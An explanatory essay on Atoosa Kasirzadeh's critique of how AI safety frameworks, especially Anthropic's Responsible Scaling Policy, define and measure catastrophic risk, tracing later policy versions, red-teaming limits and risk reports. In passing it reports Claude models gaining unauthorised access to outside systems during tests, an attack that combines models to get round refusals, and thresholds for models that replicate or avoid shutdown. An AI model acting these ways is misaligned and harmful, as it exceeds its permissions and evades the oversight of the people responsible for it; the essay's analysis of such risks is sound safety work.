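# Kasirzadeh's critique of how AI safety frameworks measure catastrophic risk

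## What does Kasirzadeh say a safety framework measures?

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that the policies leading AI companies use to manage catastrophic risk rely on weak measurement. Nobody can observe this risk directly, so a company must infer it from test results and other evidence. Kasirzadeh examines how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes that inference and finds six problems with it.

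Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher, published the paper in the online outlet Tech Policy Press on 30 September 2024 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv the next day. She was then an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a visiting faculty researcher at Google.

### Safety frameworks and the first Responsible Scaling Policy

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses catastrophic risks from its AI models and what it will do about them. It is also called a scaling policy or a frontier safety policy, "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group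 METR.

Anthropic named its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). "Scaling" here means making models more capable, mostly by training them with more computing power. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as the risk of "large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". Anthropic considered two sources of this risk. People might misuse a model, for instance to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or a model might come to act and copy itself in ways its developers never intended.

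The policy centred on a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level specified the safeguards Anthropic would need for a given degree of dangerous capability.

| Level | What a model at this level can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly nothing catastrophic: a chess program, or a language model from 2018 | None |
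| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too weak or unreliable to add much risk. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, here | Public documentation, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, security against opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks allow, or shows early signs of being able to replicate itself | Security that should stop most non-state attackers; no deployment until experts have tried and failed to get catastrophic help from the model |
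| ASL-4 | No definition yet, only an early guess | No definition yet |
| ASL-5 and above | No definition | No definition |

Kasirzadeh uses the label ASL-N for the open-ended levels above ASL-4. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to define each higher level before it trained models at the level below. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had deliberately left the upper levels largely undefined because it could not easily specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

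Anthropic set a numerical threshold for self-replication, one of the two routes into ASL-3. Testers would give the model tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, such as planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and would meet the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for misuse, the other route, and was still working out with biosecurity experts which abilities mattered and how to test for them.

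Anthropic committed to running its tests every three months and at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, leaving a sixfold buffer of effective compute before the point of real concern. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one check could therefore increase fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below that point. Anthropic also committed to pausing training if a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were not ready.

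Two competitors then published similar frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four risk categories (cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy), each rated low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue to develop it only if it scored high or lower. Dragan, King and Dafoe announced Google DeepMind's version in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024). It used "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm.

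### Measurement modelling

Kasirzadeh borrows her method from the quantitative social sciences, where researchers measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, political ideology or social class. They call these things constructs, and they call what they can observe, such as a test score or an income, indicators. A measurement model is a stated link between the indicators and the construct.

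Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, a work that Kasirzadeh cites, start with an easy case. If someone measures a person's height repeatedly with a ruler, the *n*-th reading is

*ĥₙ = h + εₙ*

where *h* is the true height and *εₙ* is the error in that reading. As long as the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches *h*. The assumption about errors can fail even for something as simple as height. On dating websites both men and women overstate theirs, men more often and by more, and no amount of averaging will remove that.

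A construct is harder to measure because no instrument can measure it directly. Kasirzadeh's example is recidivism risk, the risk that someone will offend again, which a model might infer from criminal history and drug involvement. Jacobs and Wallach describe one such model, COMPAS, which is used in the US justice system. It combines measurements of a defendant's criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency in a regression (a formula that gives each input a weight) and produces a score from one to ten. Its documentation equates recidivism with a new arrest within two years. But police sometimes arrest the wrong person, and many crimes lead to no arrest, so a score that predicts arrests well may still predict reoffending poorly.

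That is a problem of validity, the extent to which a measure captures its intended construct. Reliability is a separate property, the consistency of a measure across evaluators, occasions and contexts. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next from a model of teacher effectiveness. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the measure was probably unreliable.

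A measure can be reliable without being valid. Suppose two evaluators use the same written biology quiz to assign safety levels to ten AI models. Three of the models do badly on the quiz but can coach a novice through laboratory work, so they belong one level higher. The evaluators agree on all ten levels, but only seven are right. A third evaluator using the same quiz would make them more confident without correcting the three errors.

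We know the right answers in the invented case, but researchers seldom know them in practice. Jacobs and Wallach therefore treat validity as a matter of degree, which researchers have to support with argument and several kinds of evidence. People who study recidivism scores can at least compare them with defendants' later arrests, though arrests are an imperfect record of reoffending. In 2023, Anthropic had no past AI catastrophes to compare its safety levels with.

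### The RSP as a measurement model

Kasirzadeh applies this scheme to the RSP by treating catastrophic risk from AI as the construct. The indicators are the model's capabilities, its results on specific tasks such as CBRN questions, the findings of red-teaming (testing in which people or programs try to make a model do harmful things), and the context in which the company deploys and contains the model. The company combines these into an estimate of risk, which determines the ASL. On this reading, the ASLs are valid if they match the real level of catastrophic risk, and reliable if different evaluators, or the same evaluators in different contexts, would assign a model the same level.

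She describes the ASL as an ordinal score, which ranks models without measuring how far apart they are. The step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 may be far smaller or far larger than the step from ASL-3 to ASL-4. If Anthropic renumbered its first four levels 1, 5, 6 and 100, the scale would carry the same information. Arithmetic on the levels is therefore meaningless. Nobody can conclude from them that an ASL-4 model is twice as dangerous as an ASL-2 model, or work out how much risk ten ASL-2 models pose together. The score also doesn't distinguish between two models at the same level, even if one is close to the next threshold and the other is far from it.

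Kasirzadeh applies measurement modelling to Anthropic's policy, though Anthropic did not present the policy in those terms. Parts of the policy fit this reading well. In an appendix on misuse, Anthropic planned to work from threat models (who might attack, how, and with what consequences) to the capabilities that would make those attacks more likely, and then to tests that could detect those capabilities. This is the path from construct to indicator. Anthropic also admitted to "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of it.

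Other parts of Anthropic's framework fit Kasirzadeh's account less well. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "ASL-N" refers primarily to a set of safety measures, much as a biosafety level describes a laboratory, and that calling a model "ASL-3" is a convenient shorthand. Either of the two dangerous capabilities was enough to put a model in ASL-3, whatever the result on the other, whereas the COMPAS regression weighs its indicators together. Some of the red-teaming came after classification, when Anthropic would check whether an ASL-3 model with its safeguards switched on was fit for release, so those results are more about the safeguards than the level.

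These mismatches weaken the analogy with a statistical model, but most of the criticism still applies. Anthropic had to decide which models needed which safeguards, and it did so by inferring from tests how dangerous each model was. If that inference is wrong, the safeguards will be wrong too, whether the label belongs to the model or to the laboratory.

### Six problems and the limits of the paper

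Kasirzadeh's six problems are these:

1. Several models acting together, or one model embedded in a larger social or technical system, could cause a catastrophe that an assessment of single models would miss.
2. By counting only devastation that an AI model directly causes, Anthropic leaves out catastrophes to which AI contributes through a longer chain of events.
3. The scale of safety levels has no top, and the undefined upper levels make judgments of risk uncertain.
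4. Anthropic does not justify the numbers of deaths and dollars with which it marks out a catastrophe.
5. Red-teaming cannot cover every way of using or misusing a model, so a model that passes may still be dangerous.
6. Developers lack sufficient accountability for accurate classification, above all for false negatives, in which a model ends up at a lower level than it should.

Most of these problems concern validity. Kasirzadeh also raises reliability, but she presents no case in which two evaluators placed the same model at different levels, and version 1.0 had been in force for only a year. The sixth problem concerns the incentives of the company that applies the measure more than the measure itself.

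The paper is a conceptual analysis with no statistical model or experiment, so it identifies where the measurement might fail but doesn't estimate how often or how badly it does. Kasirzadeh studies only one safety framework closely. She writes that the analysis extends to others with similar aims, but she doesn't work through OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's would need somewhat different treatment because it scores each category of risk separately. She sketches a next step for each problem and ends with three policy paths: revising the frameworks, adding others alongside them, and bringing them under regulation. She leaves the full case for those paths to later work.

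On 15 October 2024, two weeks after the paper appeared, Anthropic replaced the version of the RSP she analysed with version 2.0. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a clearer division between capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger protection, and required safeguards. The term ASL now officially referred to the safeguards, as Anthropic had intended in the footnote in version 1.0. Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped basing its recommendations for the industry on ASLs and asked developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe.

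## Are catastrophe and the safety levels defined well enough to measure?

A test result can be evidence of catastrophic risk only if people agree, at least roughly, on what a catastrophe is. Kasirzadeh's first four problems are about definitions. Three of them concern Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk in version 1.0 of the RSP, which covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh objects to the singular "an AI model", the word "directly" and the figures. She also objects that the scale of safety levels has no top.

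### Several models at once

Kasirzadeh argues that a family of models could together exceed the threshold for catastrophic risk even if each model stays below it. One way is for an attacker to combine them, as described in Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), which she cites. For example, a capable model might refuse to write malicious software but solve hard programming problems that look innocent, while a much weaker model refuses nothing. An attacker can break the job into harmless-looking questions for the strong model and use the weak one to assemble the answers. Testers who examine the two models separately may find neither dangerous.

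Harm can also build up slowly. Kasirzadeh calls such risks accumulative in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Automation might spread through many parts of society until its combined effect is catastrophic, even if no single system poses such a threat.

Plain addition is enough to defeat a limit that applies to one model at a time. Take some invented figures: a model is acceptable if it adds less than 1% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and ten companies each release one that adds 0.3%. All ten pass. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

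*1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰ ≈ 0.03*

or about 3%. ASLs do not allow even this sum, since they are only ranks.

Kasirzadeh next suggests "model interaction simulators", hypothetical tools for predicting what models might do when they interact. She expects the results to be hard to apply to the real world and would not rely on a simulator alone. The number of combinations is another obstacle, because fifty models form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and an attacker needs only one group that works. It would be easier to let the people who red-team a new model use the other models already on the market.

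Anthropic acknowledged part of the difficulty in its early sketch of ASL-4, where it wrote that it is hard to predict what "many cooperating AIs with significant resources" will be able to do. Kasirzadeh also points out that users can make a model more capable after release, for example with scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 already accounted for some of these gains. It included whatever a model could do with the best techniques then known, provided they cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but it didn't cover techniques invented later.

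Anthropic measured each model's risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, so that it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. The rule is sensible, but it leads assessors to consider each model in isolation, which is the habit Kasirzadeh criticises.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, in force since 8 July 2026, partly addresses Kasirzadeh's critique. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that cover all its publicly deployed models together and give an overall assessment of risk. One of the policy's thresholds depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", such as those that help train their own successors, so it covers one kind of embedded model. Anthropic also writes that what matters for society is the risk from the whole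 ecosystem of developers, but the policy doesn't require it to test its models in combination with another company's.

### Indirect causes

In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", calling them important but outside the document's scope. Kasirzadeh thinks this exclusion leads developers to underestimate what could go wrong. Competition over advanced models could start an international arms race and so contribute to a war. Misinformation campaigns could gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions, and the energy that AI consumes could worsen climate change.

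The word "directly" is hard to apply even to the cases Anthropic meant to include. If a terrorist builds a biological weapon with a model's help, the terrorist causes the deaths and the model is one of several contributors. A strict reading of the definition would therefore exclude misuse, one of the policy's two main subjects. Anthropic evidently had a short and recognisable chain of events in mind, but it didn't specify how short the chain must be.

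The other half of the causal test, that the harm would not have occurred without the model, fails when models are interchangeable. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and an attacker picks one. The attack would have gone ahead with the other, so neither model was necessary, and under the definition neither caused a catastrophe. Anthropic avoids this result when assigning safety levels by ignoring rival models, but the definition of catastrophe has no such rule.

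Kasirzadeh proposes a system for analysing complex causal chains, built on statistical methods for identifying causes. She acknowledges that predicting indirect effects over long periods is enormously complex, and hopes only that constant testing and refinement would keep the predictions "somewhat relevant".

A company can test whether its own model is dangerous, but it can't test an arms race. Anthropic can find out whether Claude gives a novice workable laboratory advice, and withhold the model if it does, but it can't run a trial in which two governments compete for military advantage. Even if it could, the outcome would depend mostly on what the governments did, and it would be unclear which safeguard a bad result called for. This is a good reason to keep arms races out of the test that decides whether a company may release a model, but a weaker reason for nobody to assess them. Kasirzadeh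 suggests that other frameworks could cover indirect causes alongside the existing ones. A company also makes some of the choices that contribute to a race, such as when to release a model and how to announce it, and it can consider those choices without running an experiment.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses looser causal wording. The law, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a sufficiently large harm. A model that helps a terrorist cause such harm clearly fits this wording, even if other models could have given the same help.

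The rest of the definition is narrower. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This excludes gradual loss of trust and climate change. A cyberattack that people closely direct counts only if it meets one of the other conditions, and lawful activity of the federal government never counts. Kasirzadeh's most concrete example of an indirect cause is AI-enhanced cyber warfare that brings down critical infrastructure in several countries, and the law's definition would exclude much of that.

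Anthropic has moved further towards her position than California did. Version 3.4 of its framework does not require direct causation. Its examples of catastrophic risk include the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it has a threshold for AI that automates research, partly because rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. These harms reach people through the reactions of governments and markets, so the company has accepted that some long causal chains belong in the framework, though it assesses them by looking at the model's part in them.

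### A scale without a top

Kasirzadeh notes that Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which stop at four, but that the ASL scale continues to an undefined ASL-N. She fears that developers will put off difficult safety measures to some vague future level, and that an endless scale suggests safeguards can always keep pace with capabilities.

The contrast with biosafety levels is weaker than it looks. A biosafety level specifies how a laboratory must work, and level 4 is the strictest set of precautions. A newly discovered, more dangerous organism would also have to go into a level 4 laboratory, because there is no level 5, so the scale sets no upper limit on danger. Anthropic could have closed its own scale in the same way, by defining ASL-4 as everything more dangerous than ASL-3, but nobody would have learned more about the risk. Measurement doesn't require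 an upper limit anyway, since weight has none and people measure it well.

It matters more whether anyone has written down what puts a model at a given level. Anthropic had only guesses for ASL-4. A model might qualify if AI had become the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons, if the model could replicate itself and avoid shutdown until people made a focused effort to stop it, or if releasing it without safeguards could cause millions of deaths.

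Anthropic explained in version 1.0 that it had not defined the higher ASLs in detail because they describe systems that nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist. It said detailed definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", so it promised to write each one before it was needed.

That is a reasonable defence as long as Anthropic writes the definitions on time. In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and promised instead to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards two months later. Version 2.1 did add some thresholds that called for more than ASL-3, including one for models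 that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. But in February 2026 Anthropic still described its higher ASLs as "largely undefined".

Kasirzadeh warned that the upper levels could become a moving target, and to some extent they did. Her worry that safeguards might not keep pace fits version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy less well, because it said that the higher levels might require technical breakthroughs and that Anthropic would pause if it could not comply. By 2026, Anthropic had concluded that some safeguards might be "outright impossible" without collective action. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible". Version 3 no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause.

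Kasirzadeh proposes only that AI researchers, ethicists, policymakers and industry experts discuss whether to keep the scale of safety levels open-ended or look for more reliable upper bounds. Defining the next level before it is needed would have addressed more of her objection than setting an upper bound would.

### Thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars

Anthropic's threshold for catastrophe, "thousands of deaths", is both imprecise and unjustified. It is imprecise because it could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and unjustified because Anthropic gave no reason for excluding an event that kills 900 people. An exact threshold, such as "more than 4,317 deaths", would fix the imprecision but would still need a justification.

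Kasirzadeh is mainly concerned with how the threshold for catastrophe is justified. She asks whether it should be 10,000 deaths or 100,000, and who has the authority to decide. She also warns that a developer could argue for a higher threshold to place its system at a lower safety level.

That manoeuvre would have achieved little under version 1.0, because Anthropic assigned levels by what a model could do, and nobody had to compare an expected death toll with the figure. Anthropic's staff used the figures as a guide to what sort of danger to look for. Before Kasirzadeh's paper, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had remarked in *Responsible Scaling* that the self-replication threshold is hard to translate into risk to society. It suggested stating limits as probabilities, for example a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. The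 definition of catastrophe would matter a great deal under such a limit, since more events would count if the minimum were 1,000 deaths than if it were 10,000.

A law needs a more precise threshold than "thousands", and SB 53 sets it at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The number of people was 100 in an earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill and had dropped to 50 by the Assembly's analysis of September 2025. Legislators explained at length in the statute why California needs the law, but gave no reason there for the 50-person or the billion-dollar threshold. They also required a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not of "catastrophic risk". California's definition is therefore precise but still open to Kasirzadeh's complaint.

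If a limit on casualties and a limit on financial damage are meant to be equally grave, together they imply a dollar value for a human life. California's figures imply $20 million per casualty. Anthropic's, taken as 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, imply $100 million per death. Presumably neither intended to set such a value, but a fivefold difference is the kind of problem Kasirzadeh has in mind when she asks what principles should guide the valuation of human life.

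Kasirzadeh would put such questions to international working groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers. The groups would also consider how to count social disruption and long-term environmental damage, and how often to review the thresholds. She wants them to be international partly because countries that adopt different standards may come into conflict over them. How many deaths make a catastrophe depends partly on values, so a working group could not discover the correct number, but it could publish reasons for its choice that other people can dispute.

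The weakness is common to the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the totals ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had defined their risk tolerance, which is how much risk they are prepared to accept. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company that manages risk carefully but writes little down would do badly. They also predate version 3 of the RSP, which Anthropic published two months later.

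### Arguments in place of levels

Version 3.4 no longer includes the casualty and damage figures. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, and deals with definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents.

| | RSP version 1.0 (2023) | SB 53 (2025) | RSP version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as examples | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | No general figure; examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems |
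| Causal link | Direct, and the harm would not have occurred without the model | The model materially contributes | Not specified |
| Harm that builds up gradually | Out of scope if AI's role is indirect | Excluded, since the harm must come from a single incident | Not excluded |

The one remaining point of comparison is in Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". This is imprecise, but readers know the event and can argue about whether a given weapon would match it. In that respect it is better than "thousands of deaths".

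It is also a much higher bar, and the threshold in the general definition seems to have risen too. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly be a catastrophe under version 1.0, but is debatable under version 3.4. Kasirzadeh had warned that developers might raise the bar to escape stricter rules. The safeguards themselves show little sign of this, since Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. But a critic who thought the company had overlooked a medium-sized disaster would find that harder to prove from the newer text.

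Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its current safeguards. For future models, it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid", and it now names thresholds and recommends what a developer should be able to argue at each. For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model.

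This removes the third problem as Kasirzadeh stated it, because a scheme without levels has no undefined top level. But Anthropic must still use tests and other evidence to infer a risk it cannot observe, and the result is now a judgment in words instead of a level. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a series of numbered claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers never intended. One is that severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

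An argument can include evidence that did not fit on a scale of levels, such as experience with earlier models, but its verbal estimates of likelihood are harder to combine. If unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" and preventing its harm is "somewhat likely", a reader who takes these phrases as 1% and 60% gets a 0.4% chance of unnoticed misalignment whose harm nobody prevents. A reader who takes them as 10% and 55% gets 4.5%, more than ten times as much. Both readings are reasonable unless each phrase has a stated range of probabilities.

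Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". In Kasirzadeh's terms, this is a problem of reliability. The company would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are good enough, ideally under rules harmonised across countries. Those third parties would need some shared idea of how much harm is catastrophic and how much risk of it is tolerable, so they would face Kasirzadeh's fourth problem too.

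## Can tests show how dangerous a model is?

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a catastrophe, Anthropic would still have to find out whether a given model could help cause one. It does this partly through red-teaming. The fifth problem Kasirzadeh raises is that a model can pass these tests and still be dangerous.

### What red-teaming misses

A red team finds only what its members are skilled and inventive enough to look for. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluators can probably outperform amateur attackers but may not match a state with specialists and a large budget. Evaluators also can't easily learn how capable such a state is, because that information is classified.

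Even the best testers can't try everything. They can put a rough limit on what they have missed: if they make *n* independent attempts to get harmful help and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about

*3 / n*

So 3,000 failed attempts would put the rate below 0.1%. But at a rate of 0.1%, a million attempts by users would still produce 1,000 successes. The formula also assumes that the testers' attempts are a fair sample of what users will try. Kasirzadeh doubts this, since people may use a released model in ways that differ from both its training data and its tests. Researchers also know little about how red-teaming results carry over to new settings.

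In version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic plans to make its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting such flaws. Beating several hundred outsiders would be good evidence of the testers' skill, but it wouldn't show how many jailbreaks remain.

The overlap between the two groups' findings would help estimate how many jailbreaks exist. Suppose the internal team finds 40 and the outsiders find 30, with 12 on both lists. The internal team has then found 40% of the outsiders' jailbreaks. If it has found the same share of all jailbreaks, there are about 100, of which the two groups together have found 58. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones.

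Kasirzadeh would combine red-teaming with formal verification and monitoring of models in use. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It suits the software around a model, where engineers could prove, for instance, that no request reaches the model without passing through a filter. It is harder to apply to the model's answers, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "helping someone build a weapon".

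Monitoring doesn't require guessing what users will try, but it can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic came across these transcripts only while preparing material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

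### Safety buffers and the burden of proof

Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle to the higher safety levels until better tests exist. Under this principle, when an action might cause severe harm and scientists do not agree that it is safe, the people proposing it must show that it is not harmful.

For safety frameworks, this would mean more conservative thresholds, with a wider buffer than in version 1.0, so that a model moves up a level at a lower estimated risk. Companies would also need more proof before deploying or scaling a model, which could mean longer tests in more varied scenarios, even if that slowed them down considerably. They would release models in stages, starting in small, tightly controlled settings and expanding only after each stage produced evidence of safety.

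An invented example illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of a wider buffer. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A company tests each model and puts strict safeguards on every one that scores above a cut-off.

| | Original cut-off | More cautious cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models caught | 80% | 95% |
| Dangerous models missed | 20 | 5 |
| Share of safe models wrongly flagged | 10% | 30% |
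| False alarms | 90 | 270 |
| Dangerous models among those flagged | 80 of 170 (47%) | 95 of 365 (26%) |

The cautious cut-off catches 15 more dangerous models but raises 180 more false alarms, or 12 for each extra dangerous model caught. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 12 times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a safe one. If a miss could kill thousands of people and a false alarm only makes a model refuse some harmless biology questions, the company should clearly accept the false alarms. The choice is harder if each false alarm halts development for a year.

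A defender of safety frameworks could use the same example against Kasirzadeh. A threshold that triggers safeguards has to catch dangerous models, but it doesn't have to estimate risk accurately. Roughly three-quarters of the models flagged at the cautious cut-off are safe, so the test measures danger poorly, but it may still work well as a trigger. If so, a company can make up for an imprecise test with a wide enough buffer.

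This reply is sound as long as the safeguards are cheap and the test is at least roughly right. But the company needs to know how many dangerous models it would miss at each cut-off. The example supplies those numbers, but in reality nobody has 100 models known to be catastrophically dangerous to try a test on. A wider buffer also helps only if dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones. If the test measures the wrong ability, lowering the cut-off mostly adds false alarms.

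The reply also doesn't cover everything that Anthropic now has to decide. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain after safeguards, and it can't do that without some estimate of those risks.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic acted on a version of the precautionary principle when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When it introduced version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026, it explained that some models had clearly approached its thresholds but that it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. In such cases it had put the safeguards in place anyway.

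Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests alone didn't make a strong case that the risk was high, since a model may know a great deal of biology and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. A test that nearly every model passes would flag almost all of the 1,000 models in the example above, so it would miss very few dangerous ones but would hardly distinguish them from the rest.

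Trials with people come closer to measuring the danger. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet and AI models, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences.

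So few people finished that only a very large effect would have shown up. Even if AI help had doubled the completion rate from 7% to 14%, a trial of this size would have missed it more often than not. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about whether the models of late 2026 are safe. A clear positive result would have stayed relevant longer, because later models are unlikely to be less helpful.

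Anthropic had the same difficulty with an extensive laboratory trial it supported. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

Anthropic applied the precautionary safeguards to its own models, but it had also hoped that when a model crossed one of the policy's thresholds, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act. It found instead that its internal uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for joint action. A company can justify its own safeguards by saying that a model might be dangerous, but it needs better evidence to persuade a competitor to adopt the same ones.

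### When the safeguards are off

A correct decision about safeguards doesn't help if the safeguards aren't running. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on some contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. This affected about 50,000 people.

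Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security findings, explains that the company also raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

Anthropic wrongly believed that the stronger protections covered certain traffic. This was not a false negative in Kasirzadeh's sense, because Anthropic had already decided that the models needed those protections, and no test of the models' abilities would have exposed the gap. The gap is also not evidence that any contractor sought or received dangerous help.

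The February verdict was still wrong, because an estimate of the remaining risk depends on the safeguards as much as on the model. Suppose the company in the invented example uses the cautious cut-off, but its safeguards then fail to run on a tenth of the 95 dangerous models it has caught. Nine or ten dangerous models would be unprotected, about twice as many as the test missed. A wider buffer would not help with these, but a routine check that the filters are on might.

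### The same verdict for different reasons

A measure is reliable if different evaluators get consistent results with it. This was hard to check in 2024 because outsiders had published few assessments of the same models. By late 2026, there were some to compare.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" in February and "low" in its August report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In a later document on new models, Anthropic wrote that these incidents had increased its uncertainty. The rating therefore depends partly on how much the company knows, so it can rise even if the models haven't changed.

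In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an assessment for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but for a different reason. Anthropic had made claims about unnoticed misalignment and safeguards, and had also argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The reviewers relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

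Two assessors might both rate a model's risk "low", one because its capabilities are limited and the other because its training and safeguards are sound. If reliability means assigning the same label, their assessments agree. But limited capability stops being a reason as models improve, while sound training and safeguards might still hold. The assessors could therefore give the same rating to every model so far and disagree about the next one, and a reader who saw only the word "low" would have no warning.

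The agreement is also not fully independent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so an error in the company's evidence could have misled both sides. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

### Measuring automated research

Version 3.4 of the RSP contains a threshold for AI that automates research, and for now Anthropic applies it only to research on AI. The threshold is a useful present-day case for Kasirzadeh's approach because Anthropic describes in some detail what would count as crossing it.

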